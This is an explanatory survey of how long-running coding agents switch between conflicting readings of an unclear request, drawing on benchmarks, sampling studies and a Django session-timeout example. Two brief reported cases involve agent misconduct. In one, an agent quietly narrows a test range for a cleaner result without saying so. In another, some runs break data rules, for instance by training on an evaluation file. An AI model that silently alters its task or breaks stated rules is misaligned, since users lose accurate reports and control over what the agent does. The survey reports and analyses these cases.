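# Switching between conflicting readings of a task in long-running coding agents

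## What counts as switching between readings of a task

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. People give these agents work in ordinary language, which often allows more than one reading, or interpretation of what the task requires. Often the agent picks one reading and keeps it, whether or not it is right. But in a run that lasts hours, an agent can build toward one reading, change to another that contradicts it, and later change back, even though nothing that happened in between explains the reversal. The user then pays for the agent to build the same feature several times, and which version ships depends on when the run stops.

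### The parts of a coding agent

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* briefly defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model. This software runs the loop, supplies the tools, enforces permissions and controls what text the model sees. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent makes the same distinction, calling Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. Harnesses vary enormously in size, and the smallest of the eleven has about 100 lines, with one tool and a message list that grows without limit.

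An appendix to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a typical agent loop. The harness assembles the conversation so far and sends it to the model. If the reply includes a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. It then checks whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold, and starts again. The loop ends when the model gives an answer instead of calling a tool.

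The threshold exists because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history approaches that limit, the harness performs compaction, which means trimming the history or replacing it with a summary. According to Anthropic, the model in Claude Code writes the summary itself, keeps architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) counted seven compaction strategies across 13 open-source agents. Any of these strategies can remove the sentence that settled how to read the request.

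The full record of a run is its trajectory, or trace. *Wink* (2026) represents it as a sequence of user messages, agent messages, actions and observations. The agent's next message and action are a function of that sequence, any new user input, and background material such as the system prompt and tool descriptions. The formula has no separate term for the reading the agent has chosen so far. Unless the harness records that reading, the model must infer it again from the text at every step, and a choice made at step 12 constrains step 300 only through the words, code and tests it produced.

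### One request, two programs

In the request "sessions should expire after 30 minutes", the 30 minutes could run from login (reading A) or from the user's last activity (reading B).

Suppose a user logs in at 9:00 and clicks something every five minutes. At 9:31, a program that follows reading A shows the login page, while one that follows reading B lets the user continue, all morning if the clicks keep coming. The two readings conflict, meaning that no program can do both in response to the same click.

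Web developers call the timer in A an absolute timeout and the timer in B an idle timeout. A real system may well use both. OWASP's *Periodic Table of Vulnerabilities Insufficient Session Expiration*, a reference page from a web-security organisation, gives the example of 20 minutes of inactivity and 8 hours in total. Using both doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the request, which contains only one number. Setting both timers to 30 minutes produces A, because the timer that starts at login never runs out later than the one that restarts with every click.

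The same asymmetry makes the two programs easy to confuse in testing. A user who logs in at 9:00 and then does nothing loses the session at 9:30 under either reading. So a test that logs in, waits 31 minutes and checks for the login page will pass whichever program the agent wrote. A test can distinguish them only if the user is still active after half an hour.

Existing code can favour either reading. According to UT Austin's guidance on session settings, the cookie-age setting in Django, a Python web framework, can impose an absolute timeout, and a second setting keeps active users logged in by saving the session on every request. The two behaviours differ by a single line. In Java web applications, the ordinary configuration file sets an idle timeout. An agent that follows local convention might therefore read the same sentence as A in one project and B in another.

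Now follow an agent through a Django project over a long run:

| Decision point | What the agent does | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets the cookie age to 1,800 seconds and leaves saving on every request off | A |
| 2 | Writes a test in which an active user meets the login page at minute 31 | A |
| 3 | Hours later, while building a long form, turns saving on every request on | B |
| 4 | Rewrites the test so that the active user stays logged in | B |
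| 5 | Turns the setting off again and restores the first test | A |

The final code is exactly what the agent had after point 2, so a reviewer who looks only at the finished change will find no trace of B.

### Counting switches and returns

A decision point is a place in the trajectory where the agent does something that fits one reading and not the other. Opening the settings file doesn't qualify, since an agent would do that under A or B. Wavering in the reasoning text before any action doesn't qualify either, so an agent that goes from A to B and back to A in its reasoning, and then writes its first line of code for A, has not switched. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026), which studies agents that notice a conflict and proceed anyway, similarly treats an agent that has acknowledged a conflict but not yet proceeded as deliberating.

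A switch is a change from acting on one reading to acting on a conflicting one. A return is a switch back to a reading the agent acted on earlier. Suppose the agent in the table switches once more before it stops, so that the labels run A A B B A B. There are three switches, at points 3, 5 and 6. Two of them are returns, to A at point 5 and to B at point 6. The switch at point 3 is not a return, because the agent had not acted on B before.

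When all the readings in play conflict with one another, there is a shortcut:

returns = switches − (number of different readings used − 1)

A switch is a first arrival if the agent has not used that reading before, and a return if it has. An agent that switches three times between two readings therefore makes one first arrival and 3 − 1 = 2 returns.

The counts depend on which points in the run someone labels. If they label only points 1, 3 and 5 of the six, the sequence is A B A, which has two switches and one return. If they label only points 2, 4 and 6, it is A B B, which has one switch and no return. Adding labels within a stretch where the reading stays the same doesn't change the counts. As long as each label is right, labelling fewer points can miss switches but can't add false ones.

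Getting the labels right is harder. The closest existing model is probably *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (Wei, 2026), in which the agent declares each new hypothesis about the cause of a bug as it adopts it. Everything up to the next declaration belongs to one phase, including detours and failed commands. The declarations added 9.8% to the text the agents generated. Wei then removed them and asked an annotator who couldn't see the code to mark the phase boundaries. The annotator matched 24 of 40, compared with 11.5 for random placement. So the phases can be partly inferred from the agent's behaviour, but an observer misses many of them. These figures suggest how hard the labelling might be, but they don't measure how often agents switch readings, because an agent can go through five hypotheses about a bug while its reading of the task stays fixed.

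### When a return counts as oscillation

Oscillation means returning to an earlier reading, at least once, when no new information from the user, the tests or the code explains the return. This condition is needed because the labels alone don't show whether a return was a mistake. Suppose that between points 4 and 5 the agent opens a compliance document it had not seen before, which requires every user to re-enter a password after half an hour. The labels are still A A B B A, but going back to A is now correct.

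*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a close analogue in robotics called "action flip-flop", in which a robot's first step alternates between two nearly equal options each time it replans, although nothing relevant in its surroundings has changed. In Howard's example, the robot faces two corridors of equal length, and a rounding error or a different order of tie-breaking is enough to change its choice. The example involves simulated robots on a grid, so it is not evidence about language models. But the condition carries over well to coding agents, where alternating between readings is a fault if nothing relevant to the task has changed.

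Information should count as new only if it is new to the whole trajectory, not just to the current context window. Suppose the agent read the compliance document in the first hour, lost it in compaction, moved to B, and returned to A when it opened the document again. Forgetting explains the return, but it still counts as oscillation because neither the user nor the project supplied anything the agent had not already had, and the user went through two rewrites.

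The count measures instability, not correctness, so this rule includes some returns that improve the program. An agent that drifts to B for no reason, rereads the request and restores A has oscillated, even if the user wanted A. An agent that starts with B and never switches has a count of zero, even if the user wanted A.

### Behaviour that looks similar

Many changes of course are right. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models what an agent should do when its plan breaks partway, for instance because an airline cancels a flight it had booked. In the model, the agent should patch the plan if little of it is affected and write a new one if much of it is. If the drawbacks of a new plan outweigh its benefits, the agent should give up the goal or hand it to a person. The payoff from replanning is V − c − σD, where V is the value of the best plan still available,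 c the computation needed to produce it, D the number of planned actions that change, and σ the disruption each change causes people who had relied on the old plan. Tewari derived this result mathematically and checked it numerically, but did not observe any agents.

Tewari's model always begins with a disruption, and a justified revision of a reading likewise follows an event, such as a failing test, a document or a reply, whereas oscillation follows no such event. The formula also suggests why coding agents might be prone to oscillation. As c falls toward zero, σD is the only term left that counts against starting over. Switching between A and B in the Django project takes one line, so little keeps the agent from switching except whatever weight it gives to the user's reliance on the earlier choice.

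Drift is movement away from the original goal without a return. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with a simulated portfolio manager, told for example to minimise carbon emissions while stakeholders sent messages pressing for profit. One of their scores is the share of the budget invested in goal-aligned stocks in an undisturbed run minus the share invested in them under pressure, so 80% and 60% give a drift of 0.2. Because the score adds up investments over the whole evaluation period, an agent that left its goal and came back can get the same score as one that drifted mildly throughout. The score is a good measure of distance from the goal, but it can't be used to count how often an agent returned to it.

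In one setting of the same experiments, the agent is instructed in the system prompt to pursue profit first and go back to reducing emissions once it reaches a target, so the agent fails if it doesn't go back. A user can similarly ask an agent to count session time from the last click for tomorrow's demo, then change it back. A user can also change their mind and write, after point 2, that they meant 30 minutes of inactivity. An agent that rewrites the code to B in response has followed the new request.

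Repetition is easy to mistake for switching between readings, partly because researchers call both "oscillation". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, use "oscillatory behavior" for repeating cycles of actions. In one of their runs, an agent tried 183 times to edit the same file, failed each time, and stopped only at the cost limit. An agent can get stuck in such a loop with only one reading of the task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists a "loop rate", equal to one minus the ratio of unique actions or states to total steps. An agent that switches from reading A to reading B and back could have a loop rate near zero if it words each edit differently. Undone edits are better evidence of switching, but they are still indirect, since an agent may undo an edit merely because it had a bug. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*,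 found runs with three or more edits to the right file and none in the final patch.

Some harnesses are built to try alternatives. Rombaut found agents that make several separate attempts at a task, and others that search a tree of candidate patches. An agent that builds reading A on one branch and reading B on another, so that the user can compare them, is exploring, and each branch should get its own sequence of labels. Without branches, exploring is harder to tell from switching. Pandya and colleagues count it as iteration when an agent acknowledges the limits of one approach and then tries a genuinely different one. For readings, it seems right to also require that the agent set out to compare the two and that the comparison end in a choice.

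Each run also needs its own sequence. If the same agent runs twice on the session request, one run may produce A A A A A and the other B B B B B. This shows that the model can read the request either way, but neither run contains a switch.

These are working definitions, and the literature has no settled measure of switching between readings. Even the largest analyses measure other things. For example, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, sorted the events in 143,209 trajectories from 125 agent configurations into actions such as repository search, file editing and test execution. Such a scheme would give the changes to the session settings at points 1, 3 and 5 the same label, file editing.

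## How unclear requests leave several readings open, and how models choose one

The request "sessions should expire after 30 minutes" has two readings because its words fit both. Other requests have several readings because they leave something out. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, use "semantic ambiguity" for competing interpretations and reserve "underspecification" for missing information. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, count both as underspecification, and sort the gaps by whether they affect the goal, the context or the constraints. In the session project, the six combinations might look like this:

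| What the gap affects | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: the result the user wants | "Sessions should expire after 30 minutes" doesn't say when the clock starts | "The session code is in this folder" asks for nothing in particular |
| Context: the files, data and tools to use | "Copy the timeout from the old service", when the repository contains two old services | "Use the timeout we agreed on", when no file mentions an agreement |
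| Constraints: what the agent must not do | "Leave the login code alone", when the login and timeout code share a file | The team requires approval before anyone logs users out, but the request doesn't mention it |

An agent can discover an ambiguous phrase by rereading the request. It can't discover the approval rule that way.

In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, interpreted an ambiguous task differently. They had to test a signal search on simulated telescope data, using signal strengths from 7 to 50. The search counts a signal as detected only if its strength is at least 8. Codex used the whole range and recorded one missed signal, at 7.97. Claude Code started at 8, which gave a cleaner result, and didn't mention the change. The readings conflict because only Codex's includes signals between 7 and 8.

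### Guessing from the surroundings

Agents often fill gaps in a request without asking. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. They kept the environment and the correct action fixed and varied only the wording, with 32 versions of each request. When the request named its target exactly, the agent took only the correct action in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest descriptions of the target, this fell to 8.6%. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from what they found nearby and acted on it.

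The paper's abstract reports that 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, by touching the wrong object or doing too much, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the share was 27.0–46.3%, because agents often stopped or asked instead. How often they asked depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in one harness and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%.

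Whether an agent guesses correctly depends partly on how much it can learn from its environment. Pu and colleagues took 13 tasks, mostly office work in a simulated software company, deleted one or two details at a time to make 233 unclear versions, and ran an agent several times on each. The agent recovered what was missing in every run for only 15 versions, failed in every run for 146, and succeeded in some runs but not others for 54. For the remaining 18, the deletion had created a different but valid task, which the agent completed the same way each time.

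Replacing the details with vague phrases such as "the file" did more damage than deleting them, and the number of versions on which the agent always failed rose to 173. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase leads the agent to confidently assume the wrong thing, whereas it may notice when a detail is missing.

Models choose a reading partly from their own defaults. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2026) found that in 41.1% of cases, language models could infer requirements that the prompt left out. But underspecified prompts were twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording. Defaults are therefore an unreliable basis for choosing a reading, even when they happen to match what the user wants.

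### What each kind of gap does

Huang and colleagues measured the six kinds of gap separately. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, ranging from repairing a Python installation to scheduling a meeting, and prepared one full and six underspecified versions of each. A language model drafted the underspecified versions, and the researchers reviewed them. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each run had a 300-second limit, and nobody answered the agents' questions.

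One automatic check scored completion, which required the right result and the prescribed steps, and another scored compliance with the task's restrictions. A run succeeded only if it passed both. The table also gives the share of cases in which the same model and harness succeeded at least once in three runs, and the share in which they succeeded in all three. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

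| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | At least 1 of 3 | All 3 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 67.0% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 39.7% | 10.8% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 23.8% | 3.4% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 42.9% | 14.2% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 34.3% | 7.2% | 166,000 |
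| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 43.3% | 23.5% | 125,900 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

When results for the ambiguous and missing versions are averaged, unclear goals reduced completion the most, by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context reduced it by 51.3 points and added the most tokens, about 66,600 per run. Huang and colleagues think the agents may have used these tokens to find and compare possible sources. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but they reduced compliance by 73.0.

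The scoring makes some of these results look worse than they were, because the checks always use the full request as the answer key. For example, one full request asks for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version says "Pick a suitable summary", and an agent that writes a sensible paragraph fails because the correct answer is still a line count. Low completion therefore partly reflects how seldom agents happened to choose the intended reading. Runs in which the agent sensibly stopped to ask also count as incomplete.

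The zero for missing constraints needs even more caution, because the published example also encourages the agent to break the missing rule, which users who forget to state a rule don't usually do. The researchers removed a ban on opening certain private files, then told the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Those are the files the answer key forbids.

Agents also succeeded less consistently when requests were unclear. Of the cases that succeeded at least once, 79% succeeded in all three runs with full requests, compared with 27% with ambiguous goals. Some of that variation may come from agents choosing different readings in different runs, but mistakes and timeouts can also cause it.

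Averaged over the six underspecified versions, agents running in the Codex harness succeeded at least once in 36.1% of cases, compared with 28.1% for agents in NullClaw. But the Codex agents were less consistent, succeeding all three times in 9.7% of cases, compared with 12.1% for NullClaw. The effect of a harness also depended on the model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DS-Pro's average success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-Sol's by 8.1.

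### What answers to the agents' questions might recover

To estimate what clarification would have been worth, Huang and colleagues assumed that an agent that asked a question would then have done as well as it did with the full request:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the success rate of the same model and harness over three runs on the full version of the task. If an agent asked and failed, but had solved the full version in two of the three runs, its score rises from 0 to 0.67. If it didn't ask, its score stays the same.

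| Version | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Most of the gain is in completion, because the answers would let agents finish work they had left undone. For missing goals, estimated success is 24.1 points higher than observed success, which puts it above success for ambiguous goals. It seems that an agent with no goal often stops to ask, while an agent with an ambiguous goal can start building. This matters for switching because an agent that starts building has chosen a reading without checking it.

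Agents rarely asked about constraints. When constraints were missing, their questions reached only 4.2% of the failures that full information could have prevented.

The estimate is optimistic about the questions agents did ask, because it assumes complete answers and ignores any rule the agent had broken before asking. But it leaves out questions they could have asked and didn't, so it isn't an upper limit on what clarification could achieve.

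### The same wrong answer in every run

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) found that a model's repeated attempts at a task usually had the same result. If unclear requests made models waver, those attempts should often disagree. The experiment used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects with tests for checking the fix. Nobody had made these reports unclear on purpose. Four models attempted each task five times, and most tasks were solved in either all five runs or none.

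Mehta writes that this was true "for almost every task", which is too strong. GPT-5 solved 111 of its 250 runs and never solved 19 of the tasks. Solving 20 of the other 31 tasks every time would account for 100 successes, leaving 11 successes for the remaining 11 tasks, so at least 11 tasks had mixed results. A similar calculation gives at least 7 mixed tasks for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Mehta calls it a silent semantic failure when an agent submits a patch (a proposed code change) in all five runs and none of the patches passes the tests. The silent failure rate is the share of a model's failed runs that come from such tasks:

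silent failure rate = 5 × (number of silently failed tasks) / (number of failed runs)

GPT-5 had 19 such tasks, so its rate is 95/139, or 68%.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Silently failed tasks | Silent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

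Gemini submitted nothing in 30% of its runs, and a task with even one missing patch can't count as a silent failure. Its low rate therefore doesn't mean that it misread fewer tasks.

The rate also doesn't show that an agent made the same mistake each time, since five wrong patches could contain five different mistakes. Mehta argues that the mistakes were the same because the wrong patches for a task are "nearly identical", but the paper's own figures don't support this. The average textual overlap between wrong patches was 0.18 for Claude, 0.26 for Llama, 0.27 for GPT-5 and 0.39 for Gemini, where identical patches would score 1. All four are far above the baseline of 0.01. However, the baseline compares patches for different tasks, which usually change different files, so almost any two attempts at the same bug would look similar by that standard.

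A separate table gives the average similarity of patches across all tasks, including the solved ones. If it uses the same measure, silent failures are slightly less alike than patches in general for GPT-5 (0.27 against 0.29), Gemini (0.39 against 0.42) and Llama (0.26 against 0.31). Only Claude's are more alike (0.18 against 0.13). Mehta also calls Claude's patches the most consistent, although 0.13 is the lowest of the four overall scores. In a fairer comparison, Mehta found that silent failures were more alike than patches from failed tasks where the agent submitted only some of the time. But GPT-5 had no such tasks, because it always submitted.

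The case studies are better evidence of a repeated misreading. In one, the astronomy library Astropy was silently converting a type of array when a user added it to a table, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. Claude kept the conversion in all five of its runs and added a warning about a future change. GPT-5 made the same error in its five runs. Keeping the conversion and removing it reflect conflicting readings of the bug report. Such misreadings may be hard to correct, since asking agents to state their understanding before editing barely changed how many bugs they fixed.

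All four models failed eight of Mehta's 50 tasks in every run. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 bugs that no agent had fixed, although each needed only a simple patch. The best agents found the right file for all 12. In 10, they misjudged where or how broadly to change the code, for example by correcting a value where the program displays it instead of where the program produces it. They may have misunderstood the code rather than what the user wanted. In one of the other two, an agent had a correct fix but abandoned it partway through the run.

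### Collapse onto one interpretation

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) looked for the same pattern in requests that researchers had made unclear on purpose. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three sets of programming problems: MBPP+ (378 short exercises), HumanEval+ (164 short exercises) and LiveCodeBench (182 competition problems).

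For each problem, they sampled up to ten programs from a model, ran them on the same inputs, and grouped programs that gave the same output on every input. They stopped sampling early if a second group appeared. If all ten programs fell into one group, the model had collapsed onto a single interpretation. They called the collapse detrimental if those programs also failed the original tests.

One of the original MBPP exercises asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number, including decimals, but the tests required the largest integer. Either answer fits the description, and the user couldn't have learned from Claude's repeated answers that there was a choice.

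On the unclear versions of MBPP+, models collapsed on 50.3–73.0% of problems, depending on the model and the way the wording was unclear. Collapse was detrimental on 23–55% of problems, up from a little over 10% with the original wording. On HumanEval+, unclear wording raised the rate of detrimental collapse by a factor of 1.07 to 3.67. It made almost no difference on LiveCodeBench, where the rate was already 18–32%. Problems in HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench include sample inputs and outputs, which can make up for some of the missing wording.

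Unclear requests still made the models less consistent overall. The chance that a random input would make two sampled programs give different outputs rose by a factor of 2.79 on average. There is also good evidence that disagreement between programs is a useful warning of errors. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) used it to identify about two-thirds of incorrect programs. The two papers are compatible, since this method misses about a third of incorrect programs, and collapse explains how a wrong program can go undetected.

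A tool that asks the user for help only when samples disagree has the same weakness. Richter and Papadakis simulated one with GPT-4.1-mini on the ambiguous MBPP+ problems. Its questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, but the model reached 75.8% with the original wording. On 23.0% of the problems, the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything.

Ten matching programs are also fairly weak evidence that a model has only one interpretation available. A model that writes a different program one time in five would still produce ten matching programs about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Richter and Papadakis calculate that it takes about 300 matching samples to be 95% confident that the chance of a different program is below 1%.

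### Agreement between runs and switching within a run

Running a model repeatedly from the same request estimates P(B | request), the probability that it chooses reading B given only the request. Whether an agent switches from reading A to B hours into a task depends on P(B | request, history), where the history includes the code it wrote for A, test results, summaries and newly opened files. Either probability can be high while the other is low.

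If an agent switches from reading A to reading B and back to A in every run, as in the Django project, five runs produce five matching programs even though the agent switched readings twice in each run. Runs can also produce different programs without any switching, as in the pair of runs where one stays with A and the other with B. The code and tests an agent has already written may help keep it to its first choice.

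Richter and Papadakis sampled single functions, so their models had no long history that could change the reading. Mehta's agents worked in many steps, but the patch comparison covers only their final patches. Collapse onto one reading is probably still some evidence against frequent switching, because a model that chooses A ten times out of ten from the request alone will probably choose A again if it rereads the request and little else has changed. This evidence is weaker once the request has dropped out of the context window or the agent has found a file that favours B.

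Huang and colleagues come closest to evidence from within a run. Their tasks include extra tools that serve a different goal from the intended one, and they counted the runs in which GLM-5.3, working in the Codex harness, used these tools. It did so in 4.9% of runs with full requests and 72.8% of runs (59 runs) with ambiguous goals. In 17 of those 59 runs, the agent still completed the intended task, so it had used a tool for one goal and delivered the result for another. Some of these runs may contain a switch between readings, but an agent can call a preview tool just to look around, and the counts don't give the order of the calls.

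## How sampling can change the reading

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. Either way, the chosen token is added to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute the next set of probabilities.

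Suppose an agent working on the session request starts its plan with "Log the user out 30 minutes after". The next word might have a 70% chance of being "login" and a 30% chance of being "their", followed by "last click". Sampling that one word decides between reading A and reading B. If the word is "login", the model writes the setting, the test and the comments with that sentence in its context. Each of them makes A more probable at the next step, although the request still supports both readings as well as it did before.

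### How one token can tip a plan

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how often single tokens have this kind of effect. At each token position in an answer from GPT-3.5, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, generated 30 continuations from each, and compared the final answers.

One of their questions required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Continuations sampled from points within the first 33 tokens of the answer most often ended with Robin Tunney, which is correct. Token 34 was "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Continuations sampled after that token most often ended with Mia Sara. The original answer then supported this error with another, crediting her with a film she wasn't in.

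A statistical test found at least one abrupt change of this kind in 27–43% of answers to mathematics and knowledge questions, with 30 questions per task. In most of the other answers, the model favoured one outcome from the start. Unlikely forks also add up over a long text. Bigelow and colleagues estimate that a sampled answer has only a 13–33% chance, depending on the task, of avoiding every token that would have substantially changed the outcome. (The formula printed in the paper would make this chance rise with length, so the figures presumably come from the standard one, which multiplies the chances of surviving each token.)

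They compare this with human speech. Someone who says "hole" when they meant "hotel" will usually correct the word, but a language model may change the story to fit the mistake.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and its answers were short. There is also evidence that a model's answer is sometimes determined before the visible text states it. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* cites earlier experiments in which researchers cut off a model's reasoning partway and forced an answer, which was often the same one the model gave after its full reasoning. On easy problems, signals inside the model indicated the answer well before the reasoning ended. For a request with a strong default reading, resampling one word of the plan may therefore change very little.

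*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent trying to fix a numerical-precision bug. At its third turn, the agent could just as easily have opened the test file, the implementation or the documentation. It opened the test file, found the relevant tolerance and fixed the bug. In a second run that branched off at the same turn, it opened the documentation, never found the right tolerance and failed. The paper acknowledges that one such pair can't prove the choice of file caused the difference, because everything after that turn was random too.

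### Identical runs of coding agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected far more runs. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, at each model's recommended temperature and at temperature 0. They ran each combination of model, harness and temperature ten times on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories that averaged 31 tool calls each.

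The same agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. If tasks succeed or fail independently of one another, two runs on the same task would end differently a little over one time in five (2 × 500 × 0.015² = 0.225).

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. In all six combinations of model and harness, the standard deviation was at least as large as at the recommended temperature, although ten runs are too few to show that it rose. The remaining randomness comes from hardware and software. For example, servers process requests in batches, and a change in the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide which one is chosen.

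Temperature 0 can also reduce the number of tasks a model solves. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2 did about equally well at both settings.

To find out when runs separate, Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories on the same task:

first divergence = the smallest k for which token k differs between the two runs

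Divergence typically came within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview, the median point of divergence was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0.

These figures are less dramatic than they sound. If two runs have a constant chance of differing at each token, a median of 56 implies a chance of about 1.2%. At that rate, almost no pair would stay identical for 500 tokens, and most agent runs are much longer. The differing tokens may also mean the same thing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) criticises methods that look for forks wherever a model is uncertain about the next token, because they often flag harmless variants such as "company" and "company's".

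In one pair of runs, a small difference in wording preceded a large difference in outcome. Qwen3-32B tried twice, at temperature 0, to make Django's Paginator class iterable. The runs shared their first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

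The agent read the task the same way in both runs, so the split changed its method and not its goal. As with the precision bug, a single pair of runs doesn't show that the wording at token 94 caused the failure. Showing this would take many continuations from each side of the split, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment. It would also help to know whether both next steps were reasonable at the time. *SWE-Trail* (2026) checks this in an audit of 51 bug reports that an agent sometimes fixed and sometimes didn't. A language model first uses the outcomes to find an early difference between a successful run and a failed one. It then judges the two next steps without seeing how either run ended.

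Both harnesses in the 60,000-run experiment kept the complete history, so the experiment did not test whether compaction adds randomness, including by removing the text that keeps a choice stable.

Randomness also has a limited effect on whether a run succeeds. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) measured how strongly success clusters by task in four large sets of coding runs, using a coefficient that is 1 when every run of a task has the same outcome. The coefficient ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so most of the variation in success was between tasks, and perhaps 20% to 30% was between runs of the same task.

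Even that remainder can't be attributed to different readings. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents an explicit goal, to improve a program that predicts flight delays, as scored on flights the agents couldn't see. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The agents all knew what to improve, but the quality of their programs still varied widely. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107 on the study's accuracy scale, larger than the average difference of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairings.

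Sampling may even affect whether an agent obeys a written rule. All 312 runs had the same instructions, but ten broke one of the task's data rules, for instance by training on the labelled evaluation file. The models ran on hosted services that could have changed between runs, so sampling may not have been the only cause.

### When do agents' actions diverge?

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared agents' actions instead of their tokens, so that differences in wording were not counted. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several documents, and the agents could only search, retrieve a document or finish. A smaller experiment used 50 SWE-bench tasks, with five runs per model and task. The last column gives the standard deviation of the number of steps as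 a percentage of the average.

| Model | Correct answers, HotpotQA | Different action sequences in 10 runs | Average steps, SWE-bench | Variation in steps, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 53.3 | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 10.5 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 81.8 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 27.9 | 68.9% |

The models ranked in the same order for consistency on both benchmarks, but the coding result measures only how long the runs were. Two runs of 50 steps could build different programs, and runs of 20 and 80 steps could build the same one.

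Mehta reports that Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Mehta also reports that pairs of Claude runs agreed on their second action only 74% of the time. These figures can't both be right under one definition of an action, since runs that rarely diverge must nearly always agree. Perhaps one figure counts the wording of a search and the other counts only the choice of tool. This inconsistency casts doubt on the claim that divergence is concentrated at step 2, but not on the finding that Llama diverges earlier than the others.

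At temperature 0, Claude and Gemini each produced the same action sequence in all five runs of each of 20 questions, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 distinct sequences per question and Llama averaged 2.3. These runs varied much less than the coding agents' runs at temperature 0, probably in part because these were only about five steps long.

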